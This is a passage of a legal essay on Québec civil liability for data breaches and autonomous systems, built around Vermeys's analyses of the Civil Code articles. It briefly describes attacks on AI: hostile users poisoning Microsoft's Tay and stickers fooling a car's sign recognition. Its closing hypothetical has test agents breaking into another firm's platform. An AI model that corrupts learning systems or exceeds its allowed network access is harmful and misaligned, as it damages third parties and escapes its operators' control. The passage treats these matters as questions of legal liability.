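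The Quebec Superior Court's *Harguindeguy c. Suncor Énergie inc* (2025) concerns a June 2023 attack on Petro-Canada, a chain of filling stations. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's overview, *Data Breach Class Actions* (2026), the judge authorized the class action, including a claim for punitive damages that he found poorly developed, but refused to order the company to provide credit monitoring in the meantime. As of May 2026, no Quebec court had awarded punitive damages against a class-action defendant under section 93.1 of the private-sector privacy law.

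The legal magazine *Canadian Lawyer* lists the losses that the plaintiff alleged. Most are familiar from *Lamoureux*, such as stress and the need to watch one's accounts. He also paid for a monitoring service, the kind of expense that Royer lacked. The list also includes cash-machine fees for customers who had to pay cash while a Petro-Canada program was out of service. These fees stem from a loss of availability, and customers would have faced them even if the attackers had not read any customer's file. Including them is a small example of the wider approach Vermeys recommends.

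Québec law is fairly favourable to plaintiffs at this stage. McCarthy Tétrault reports that plaintiffs in Ontario and Alberta who sue a hacked company must now generally rely on negligence and show real financial loss. British Columbia law may be more favourable than Québec's, because the province's privacy statute appears to allow a claim without proof of harm. In Québec, the plaintiff must have suffered consequences but can prove them later. Many cases never reach that point. The Quebec Superior Court (2026) authorized an action against the cosmetics company Estée Lauder for settlement purposes only, which leaves the legal question of injury undecided.

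### Why notice matters

People can't sue over a breach they don't know about. Since September 22, 2022, section 3.5 of Québec's private-sector privacy statute has required businesses to notify the people affected and the province's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, when a confidentiality incident creates a risk of serious injury. Vermeys notes that the duty doesn't cover trade secrets or files corrupted by a software bug.

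A breach notice gives victims a company to investigate and a date to compare with later frauds. Its wording may also become evidence. In *Royer*, the judges relied partly on the bank's email, which apologised for the "understandable worry" it had caused. Notice also affects how much a victim can recover, because under article 1479 a defendant isn't liable for any worsening of the injury that the victim could have avoided. A customer who ignores a warning to cancel a card may have to bear the later charges.

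Notice loses much of this value when it comes late. Vermeys cites an intrusion at the retailer TJX that began in July 2005 and affected about 45 million cardholders. TJX discovered it only in December 2006. By the time a company in that position writes to its customers, fraudsters may already have used the data, and other companies may also have had breaches.

Too many notices can also be a problem, since people stop reading them. Companies disagree about what is serious. One pharmacy, for example, reported a soaked and disintegrating box of medicines because the delivery person might have seen customers' details. Vermeys suggests that Alberta's system may work better. There, businesses notify the privacy commissioner, who can order them to warn the people affected.

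He suspected that most Québec businesses were not reporting at all. A newspaper had found that about thirty reported an incident between September 22 and November 28, 2022, or roughly one every two days. He compared this with a survey by CyberEdge, a research firm, in which 80.7% of Canadian businesses had suffered a cyberattack in 2020:

- 879,767 Québec businesses × 80.7% = about 709,972 businesses attacked in a year
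- 709,972 ÷ 365 = about 1,945 a day
- 1,945 × 2 days = 3,890 businesses attacked for each one that reported

Vermeys concedes that the result is very approximate. CyberEdge did not give its sample size for 2020, and a year later it described its figures for individual countries as anecdotal. The calculation assumes that Québec resembles the rest of Canada, ignores businesses outside the provincial statute, and treats every attack as a confidentiality incident. It also leaves out the requirement of serious injury, which excludes many incidents. Rounding also affects the result, since thirty reports in 67 days would give a ratio of about one in 4,300.

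Vermeys argues that reporting is low even if one rejects the calculation. He cites an American estimate that 85% of attacks go undetected and an IBM figure of 277 days to detect and contain one. These figures help explain why customers receive few notices, but they don't show that companies are breaking the law, because the duty begins only when a business has reason to believe an incident has occurred. The calculation covers only the first ten weeks of the new duty, a year before its penalties took effect in September 2023. Fines can now reach $25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, so the calculation is a poor guide to what companies do today.

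### The car that misses a stop sign

Victims of a data breach often know what went wrong but not where, while someone harmed by an autonomous system knows which machine did the damage but may not know what went wrong inside it. In his 2018 article, Vermeys gives four possible causes for a hypothetical smart car's failure to stop at an intersection.

The brakes may have been faulty. This is the easiest case, because an engineer can examine them and find the broken part. The claim is then against the car's manufacturer. Alternatively, the programmer may have left out the instruction to stop. An expert who reads the code might find the gap, and the natural defendant would be the programmer or their employer.

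The training data may also have been incomplete, so that the intersection resembled nothing in the car's database. There are then more possible defendants, including the programmer, the person who trained the algorithm and whoever holds the database. Vermeys mentions that after an Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, some commentators thought it had mistaken her for a cyclist because she was pushing a bicycle.

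Finally, a sticker on the sign may have made it unrecognisable to the car's sensors. Whoever put it there is clearly at fault but will probably be impossible to find. The victim might then argue that the programmer should have protected the car against such tricks, which would put the programmer in the same position as the gun owner. Vermeys cites a 2017 news report that stickers could confuse self-driving cars, so a programmer working after that date would struggle to argue that the danger was unpredictable.

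Under article 1478, people who jointly cause an injury share liability in proportion to the seriousness of their faults. Vermeys thinks the manufacturer's share is relatively simple to separate from the programmer's, at least when another company has converted an ordinary car into an autonomous one. He cites a Florida statute that protects the original manufacturer from claims over defects introduced by the conversion. Dividing liability between the programmer, the trainer and the database holder is much harder. A draft resolution of the European Parliament proposed increasing the trainer's share with the length of the robot's training, but length is a poor guide to how careful the trainer was.

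The opacity of autonomous systems makes it hard to trace the cause of a harm. A court could order the companies to disclose their code, but reading it might take experts an enormous number of hours, and a system that has learned from data may make decisions that its own programmer can't explain. Some authors therefore want autonomous systems to explain each decision. Vermeys finds this reasonable but demanding, because investigators would also need the training data and an account of everything the system interacted with, physical and digital. On this last point he refers to his article with Giuffrida and colleagues, which considers artificial intelligence together with connected devices and self-executing "smart" contracts. For example, a car may depend on maps from one company and traffic data from another, and either could have contributed to the error.

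An expert may be able to identify the cause without explaining the network's internal calculations. If the car recorded what its cameras saw, the expert could run the same images through the software with the sticker digitally removed and see whether it would then have stopped the car. This test wouldn't show whether the people who assembled the data had been careless, which a plaintiff relying on fault must prove.

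Vermeys therefore doubts that article 1480, which helped the victim of two viruses, will help here. The bookshop could show that both senders had neglected their security, and only lacked proof of which copy did the damage. The car's victim may be unable to show that the programmer, the trainer or the database holder did anything wrong. The article relieves a victim of proving which fault caused the injury, but the victim must still prove each fault. Vermeys's objection is about evidence, so article 1480 should apply if documents showed that the programmer had skipped a safety test and the trainer had ignored gaps in the data, and either failure could explain the accident. The victim could then recover the full damages from either one, leaving the two to settle their shares.

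### Public insurance for road injuries

A pedestrian hit by this car in Québec would not need to prove any of this. *Preparing Québec for the arrival of connected and automated vehicles*, an issues paper from the AMF, the province's financial regulator, explains that a public plan compensates people for bodily injury from automobile accidents regardless of fault. The plan replaces the right to sue over that injury. The vehicle's owner is liable for property damage, with some exceptions, and must carry insurance.

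The example is also somewhat remote from conditions in Québec, where 2018 amendments to the Highway Safety Code banned the more highly automated vehicles from public roads except in pilot projects.

The causes of the accident still matter to whoever pays first. An owner's insurer may try to recover its money from a manufacturer or software company, and would have to show what went wrong. In a pilot project, the government may require the manufacturer, distributor or promoter to reimburse the public plan. Victims themselves face the full difficulty of proving the cause when the machine isn't an automobile, such as a shop robot that knocks over a customer.

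## Who answers for an autonomous system

If a shop robot knocks over a customer, the customer can't sue the robot, because it has no legal personality. In his 2018 article, Vermeys therefore treats an autonomous agent as a thing that somebody can own. The Code already makes people liable for damage caused by things, so he first examines whether those rules work for learning machines. He then considers two changes a legislature could make: giving the machine legal personality or creating a liability regime specifically for it.

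### Autonomy without movement

Article 1465, which makes a custodian liable for a thing's autonomous act unless they disprove fault, seems well suited to autonomous agents. But autonomy has traditionally been understood as movement. According to Baudouin's treatise, the article applies only if no human directly intervened in causing the harm and the object had some "mobility or dynamism". A driverless car that hits a pedestrian meets both conditions, but a chatbot that defames someone would not meet the second because it has no moving parts.

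Vermeys gives two reasons for including the chatbot. The first is that dynamism can also mean that the object played an active part in producing the harm, as the treatise accepts. A chatbot that composes an insult plays an active part, while a server that only stores someone else's letter presumably doesn't. The second is that the article never mentions movement, and courts can apply an old text to a later invention if the text's purpose justifies it and its wording is general enough.

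The argument about the meaning of dynamism is the stronger of the two because a broad reading of the word is consistent with the Minister of Justice's commentary on article 1465. The requirement that the act be attributable to the thing's own dynamism appears in that commentary as well as in court decisions and scholarship, so dropping the requirement would mean disregarding the commentary.

### Who has custody

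The user of a thing normally has custody of it, but Vermeys doubts that this holds for autonomous agents. He relies on the French jurist Jean Carbonnier, who thought that a custodian must be able to master all the elements of the thing, perhaps including its "internal secrets", because otherwise they cannot prevent the damage. The shopkeeper who runs the robot has never seen its code, which the developer may protect as a trade secret, and the robot may have learned behaviour that nobody programmed into it.

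Vermeys finds that the programmer also lacks control, because a system that uses deep learning gradually goes beyond its original programming.

Taken literally, Carbonnier's test would leave many learning machines without a custodian, so article 1465 would not cover the things that act most autonomously. The custodian is better identified as whoever could have restricted the machine, corrected it or switched it off. Lavery's *La responsabilité des biens intelligents* (2023), a bulletin from a Québec law firm, distinguishes the person who controls the object while it is in use from the person who controls the algorithm. Either could be liable if their fault contributed to the harm. For instance, the shopkeeper decides where and when the robot runs, while the developer decides which updates it receives.

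The law is just as unsettled for cars. According to Fasken's *Self-Driving Vehicles and Civil Liability*, a bulletin from another Canadian firm, a driver who activated the system as the manufacturer instructed could argue that they did not have custody of it. A court might respond that the driver maintained the system and chose to turn it on. The driver's argument is weaker for a car that controls only its speed or steering than for one that needs no human at all.

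Finding a custodian may not help the victim much. Vermeys thinks a user will disprove fault fairly easily, since nobody expects a reasonable person to master a neural network. This view is too generous to users. In 2004 he expected administrators to install well-known patches, which they could do without understanding the source code. A careful shopkeeper can likewise follow the instructions, install updates and keep a heavy robot out of a crowded aisle without knowing how it recognises people.

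### Tay and the safety defect

The victim can also sue the machine's manufacturer, without having to prove that anyone was careless. Article 1468 makes the manufacturer, distributors and suppliers of a movable thing liable for injury that a safety defect causes to a third person. Under article 1469, the defect may lie in the design or manufacture, in poor preservation or presentation, or in a lack of sufficient warnings.

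Vermeys gives the example of a smart smoke detector that stays silent during a fire. He notes that the terms of use for one such detector, Nest, disclaimed responsibility for defects in other companies' software. In Québec, a clause like this would have no effect on a claim for burns. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability simply by blaming its supplier. Lavery cites a 2016 Court of Appeal decision, *Venmar Ventilation*, in which the maker of an air exchanger remained liable even though the defect came from a subcontractor's motor.

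Vermeys's most original example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from what people wrote to it. Hostile users bombarded it with inflammatory messages, and within a day it was posting racist ones of its own. Although the algorithm had worked perfectly, Vermeys argues that anyone harmed by Tay's messages was the victim of a safety defect, because the programmers had let strangers influence its behaviour so directly. An attacker can corrupt a learning system by rewriting its code or, less conspicuously, by feeding it false data. In information-security terms, the system's data has then lost its integrity.

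This argument connects Vermeys's work on information security with his work on autonomous systems, and it changes what the victim must prove. Someone who sues over an unpatched server under article 1457 must show that the company was careless. If poor security is also a safety defect, the victim need only prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, and the manufacturer must then establish a defence. Because the French word *sécurité* means both safety and security, the step from poor security to a safety defect looks easier than it is. The Code's test is whether a product offers the safety that a person is normally entitled to expect, and Vermeys concedes that some people would say offensive messages have nothing to do with safety. His reasoning is more convincing for a medical chatbot that recommends a fatal dose after someone corrupts its data.

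It is also uncertain whether article 1468 covers software by itself. Fasken's *Québec's Product Liability Laws And Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats a self-driving system as a feature of a car, which is plainly a movable thing. But customers usually license standalone software, which is more like renting it than buying it, and courts have hardly considered whether its developer is a "manufacturer". In 2022 the Superior Court authorized a class action over claims that the video game Fortnite is addictive, and suggested, without deciding, that the rules on defective products could apply to a game. Fasken also mentions a ruling that treated an agricultural producer as a manufacturer because it controlled production, and thinks a court could reason similarly about a developer. Vermeys's use of article 1468 for Tay is therefore arguable, but no Québec court has confirmed it.

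### What the maker could have known

Under article 1473, a manufacturer escapes liability by showing that the victim was aware of the defect, or was in a position to discover it or to anticipate the injury. It also has a defence if nobody could have known of the defect, given the state of knowledge when it made, distributed or supplied the thing. In 2018 Vermeys saw this second defence as a serious obstacle for victims, because deep learning was still young.

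Vermeys quoted only part of the defence. Mariève Lacroix (2021) explains in *Portrait-robot de la responsabilité du robot* that the manufacturer must also prove that it was not negligent in its duty to inform once it learned of the defect. Lavery adds that this duty continues as knowledge of the risks advances. A developer that discovers a dangerous weakness after launch therefore can't stay silent and rely on its earlier ignorance.

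For a chatbot like Tay, the defence was already doubtful in 2016, since Vermeys cites a 2012 article on poisoning attacks against machine learning. In 2026, a developer can hardly claim that nobody could have known that hostile users may corrupt a system that learns from them. An audit that missed the flaw wouldn't establish the defence, because article 1473 refers to the state of knowledge, not to what one auditor found, although Vermeys argued in 2004 that a flaw was probably unforeseeable if a professional auditor had missed it.

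Whether a developer can argue that nobody could have predicted a defect depends largely on how specifically a court describes the defect. It is better understood as the weakness that let a chatbot produce a particular sentence, such as allowing strangers to retrain the system without any filter, than as the sentence itself. The exact sentence a learning system produces is nearly always unpredictable, so a defence based on that alone would almost always succeed. If the defect is the underlying weakness, the defence is useful only for new kinds of failure.

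A well-known failure also helps the manufacturer because the victim could more easily have foreseen it. A person who relies on a chatbot's legal advice despite a clear warning may therefore lose their claim, but a stranger whom the chatbot defames had no such warning.

### Can the machine itself be liable?

Some authors would avoid these difficulties by making the machine a legal person. A draft European Parliament resolution proposed that the most sophisticated autonomous robots become "electronic persons" with a duty to repair the harm they cause. Legal systems have already, at times, given legal personality to temples, idols and ships.

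Vermeys's practical objection to robot personality is that a machine, unlike a company, has no assets from which to compensate victims. He accepts that compulsory insurance or a common fund, like those that pay for oil spills, could supply the money. The American author Curtis Karnow proposed in 1996 that developers have each agent certified and pay a premium that rises with its intelligence. Vermeys's more basic objection is that a program that wins at Go has shown intelligence but not the reason that article 1457 requires. He agrees with the French jurist Nathalie Nevejans that the idea of robot personality is "as useless as it is incongruous".

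A machine can't commit a fault under article 1457 as it stands, because it lacks reason. That doesn't rule out a legislature making one liable, since a company has no reason of its own either and can still be liable. Lacroix notes the important difference that human beings represent and direct every company.

Lacroix, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, shares Vermeys's premise that a robot can't commit a fault because it can't understand its acts or their consequences. She then asks whether it could be liable without fault. Article 49 of the Québec Charter of human rights and freedoms allows the victim of an "unlawful interference" with a protected right to have it stopped and to obtain compensation. In *de Montigny v. Brossard* (2010), the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that unlawful interference often coincides with civil fault, and Lacroix stresses that the two don't always coincide.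 In her theory, an interference is unlawful if it breaches, without justification, a norm that protects someone else's legitimate interest. A robot that read a patient's diagnosis aloud in a waiting room might fit this description, even if it didn't understand what it was doing.

Lacroix concludes that this route also fails, because the Charter applies only between persons and the robot would already have to be a legal person before anyone could sue it. She considers a robot an object and says a human being is always behind its actions. Giving robots legal personality, she warns, could also shield their makers and custodians from liability. She would prefer compulsory insurance and a state compensation fund, similar to Québec's automobile insurance plan. Victims would be paid without having to identify who was at fault, although registration and insurance would make robots more expensive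 to own.

### The rule for animals

Vermeys finds a more coherent model in article 1466, which requires the owner of an animal to repair the harm it causes, even if the animal was in someone else's custody or had escaped. This liability is strict, so the owner can't avoid it by proving they were careful. Vermeys supports the comparison with a 2015 remark by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that a computer could learn about as well as a frog. The remark is long out of date, but the rule doesn't depend on the animal's intelligence.

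Vermeys suggests replacing the word "animal" with "algorithm" in the rule that makes owners liable for harm their animals cause. Someone who buys an Echo speaker owns the device, but Amazon still owns the software, Alexa. If Alexa harmed somebody, Amazon would pay. Vermeys thinks this makes sense because the company is best placed to limit the risk. For open-source software, which has no obvious owner, he cites Nevejans's view that whoever developed the harmful application should in principle be responsible.

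Applying article 1466 literally to autonomous systems would go further than Vermeys suggests. He would have a person who misuses an Echo share the liability, but the article makes anyone who uses an animal liable together with its owner, even if they use it properly. Every household with an Echo could then be strictly liable alongside Amazon, so a legislature would have to reword the part about users.

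Lacroix rejects the analogy between robots and animals because the Code describes animals as sentient beings with biological needs, which robots are not. Vermeys admits this difference, but it matters less for his purpose because he borrows the rule about who pays, not the animal's legal status.

Vermeys draws a second comparison with the law of slavery, an institution he says he finds repugnant. In some American states a master was liable for every wrong a slave committed, and Vermeys sees this as a way to compensate victims, since slaves had no money to pay them. The comparison adds little because it leads to the same strict liability as the animal rule, and his own notes show that owners in other states were not liable for slaves' intentional wrongs.

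Vermeys also says that article 1465 would probably lead to a similar result to the animal rule. This is hard to reconcile with his view that a user can easily disprove fault. If the shopkeeper proves that they ran the robot carefully, the injured customer recovers nothing under article 1465, whereas under the animal rule the owner of the robot's software would pay in full. The results are similar only when the custodian is the developer and can't prove that it was careful.

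| Rule | Who pays | What the victim proves, besides injury and causation | What lets the defendant escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1457 | Whoever was at fault | Fault | Victim's failure to prove fault |
| Article 1465 | Custodian | Custody and an autonomous act | Proof of having committed no fault |
| Article 1468 | Manufacturer, distributor or supplier | Safety defect | A defence under article 1473 |
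| Article 1466, adapted to algorithms | Owner of the algorithm | Ownership | Proof of care is not enough |

### Legislating too early

Vermeys is interested in the animal rule, but he advises legislatures not to hurry. He quotes the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who doubted lawyers' predictions about technology and wrote that "the blind are not good trailblazers". A District of Columbia statute on autonomous cars, for example, placed responsibility on the person in the control seat who was ready to take over. Vermeys observes that, read literally, the statute would ban a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Utah repealed its 1995 law on digital signatures in 2006, partly because the law had imposed a badly chosen technology.

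These examples are evidence against rules that assume a particular design, but they are weaker evidence against strict liability for an algorithm's owner, which doesn't assume any design. Waiting may also leave a victim uncompensated if the custodian was careful and the maker couldn't have known of the defect.

Others have since taken similar positions. According to Éditions ENI's *Intelligence artificielle*, the European Union abandoned a proposed directive on civil liability for AI in 2025 to avoid making its rules too complex. In testimony to a parliamentary committee in Ottawa (Chambre des communes, *Témoignages*, 2025), the lawyer Antoine Guilmain recommended looking for gaps in existing law, including liability law, before adding to it. By contrast, Fadaei Kermani (2025) argued in a student research poster at the Université de Sherbrooke that articles 1457 and 1468 suit generative AI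 poorly and that Québec should give risk-based liability a larger role.

In 2026 Québec still has no general liability regime for AI, so the articles that Vermeys analysed continue to apply. Fasken describes the reimbursement rule for automated-vehicle pilot projects as the province's only explicit legislative response to the shift of risk from drivers to manufacturers. Droit-inc's *Une structure sans cadre réglementaire* ("A structure without a regulatory framework", 2026) commented on Canada's new AI strategy. A month later, Droit-inc's *Réformes majeures aux lois fédérales régissant la protection de la vie privée* (2026) covered major reforms of federal law on privacy and AI chatbots. Civil liability is mainly a provincial matter, but a breach of a federal standard could help a victim prove fault.

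The Laboratoire de cyberjustice's list of Vermeys's publications contains nothing on AI liability after the 2018 article. But the list omits his 2021 chapter and his 2023 column, so it doesn't prove he has stopped writing about the subject.

### When the developer also runs the system

The shopkeeper and the robot's developer are different people. Suppose instead that a company tests its own agents in a cybersecurity exercise, and the agents break into another firm's platform and cause it a loss. Vermeys doesn't discuss such a case. The following analysis applies his categories to it, assuming that Québec law governs the claim.

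The company developed and ran the agents, so a court would not have to choose between user and programmer. There is a strong case that the company had custody of the agents, because it had the power to supervise them, limit their network access and shut them down, although it could argue that it did not control their decisions. If the court found custody, article 1465 would require the company to prove that it committed no fault, and a developer can't plead a layperson's ignorance of neural networks. The break-in would suggest a gap in supervision, but the court would still have to decide whether a prudent developer would have closed it.

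Article 1468 fits less well, because the company was testing the agents, not supplying them to a customer. Under the animal rule, the company would pay as the owner of the software even if its precautions had been excellent, just as a farmer pays for the damage caused by an escaped bull.

If the injured firm sued under article 1457, it would have to prove that the company's safeguards fell short of what a prudent developer would have used. Article 1465 would instead require the company to prove that its safeguards met that standard.
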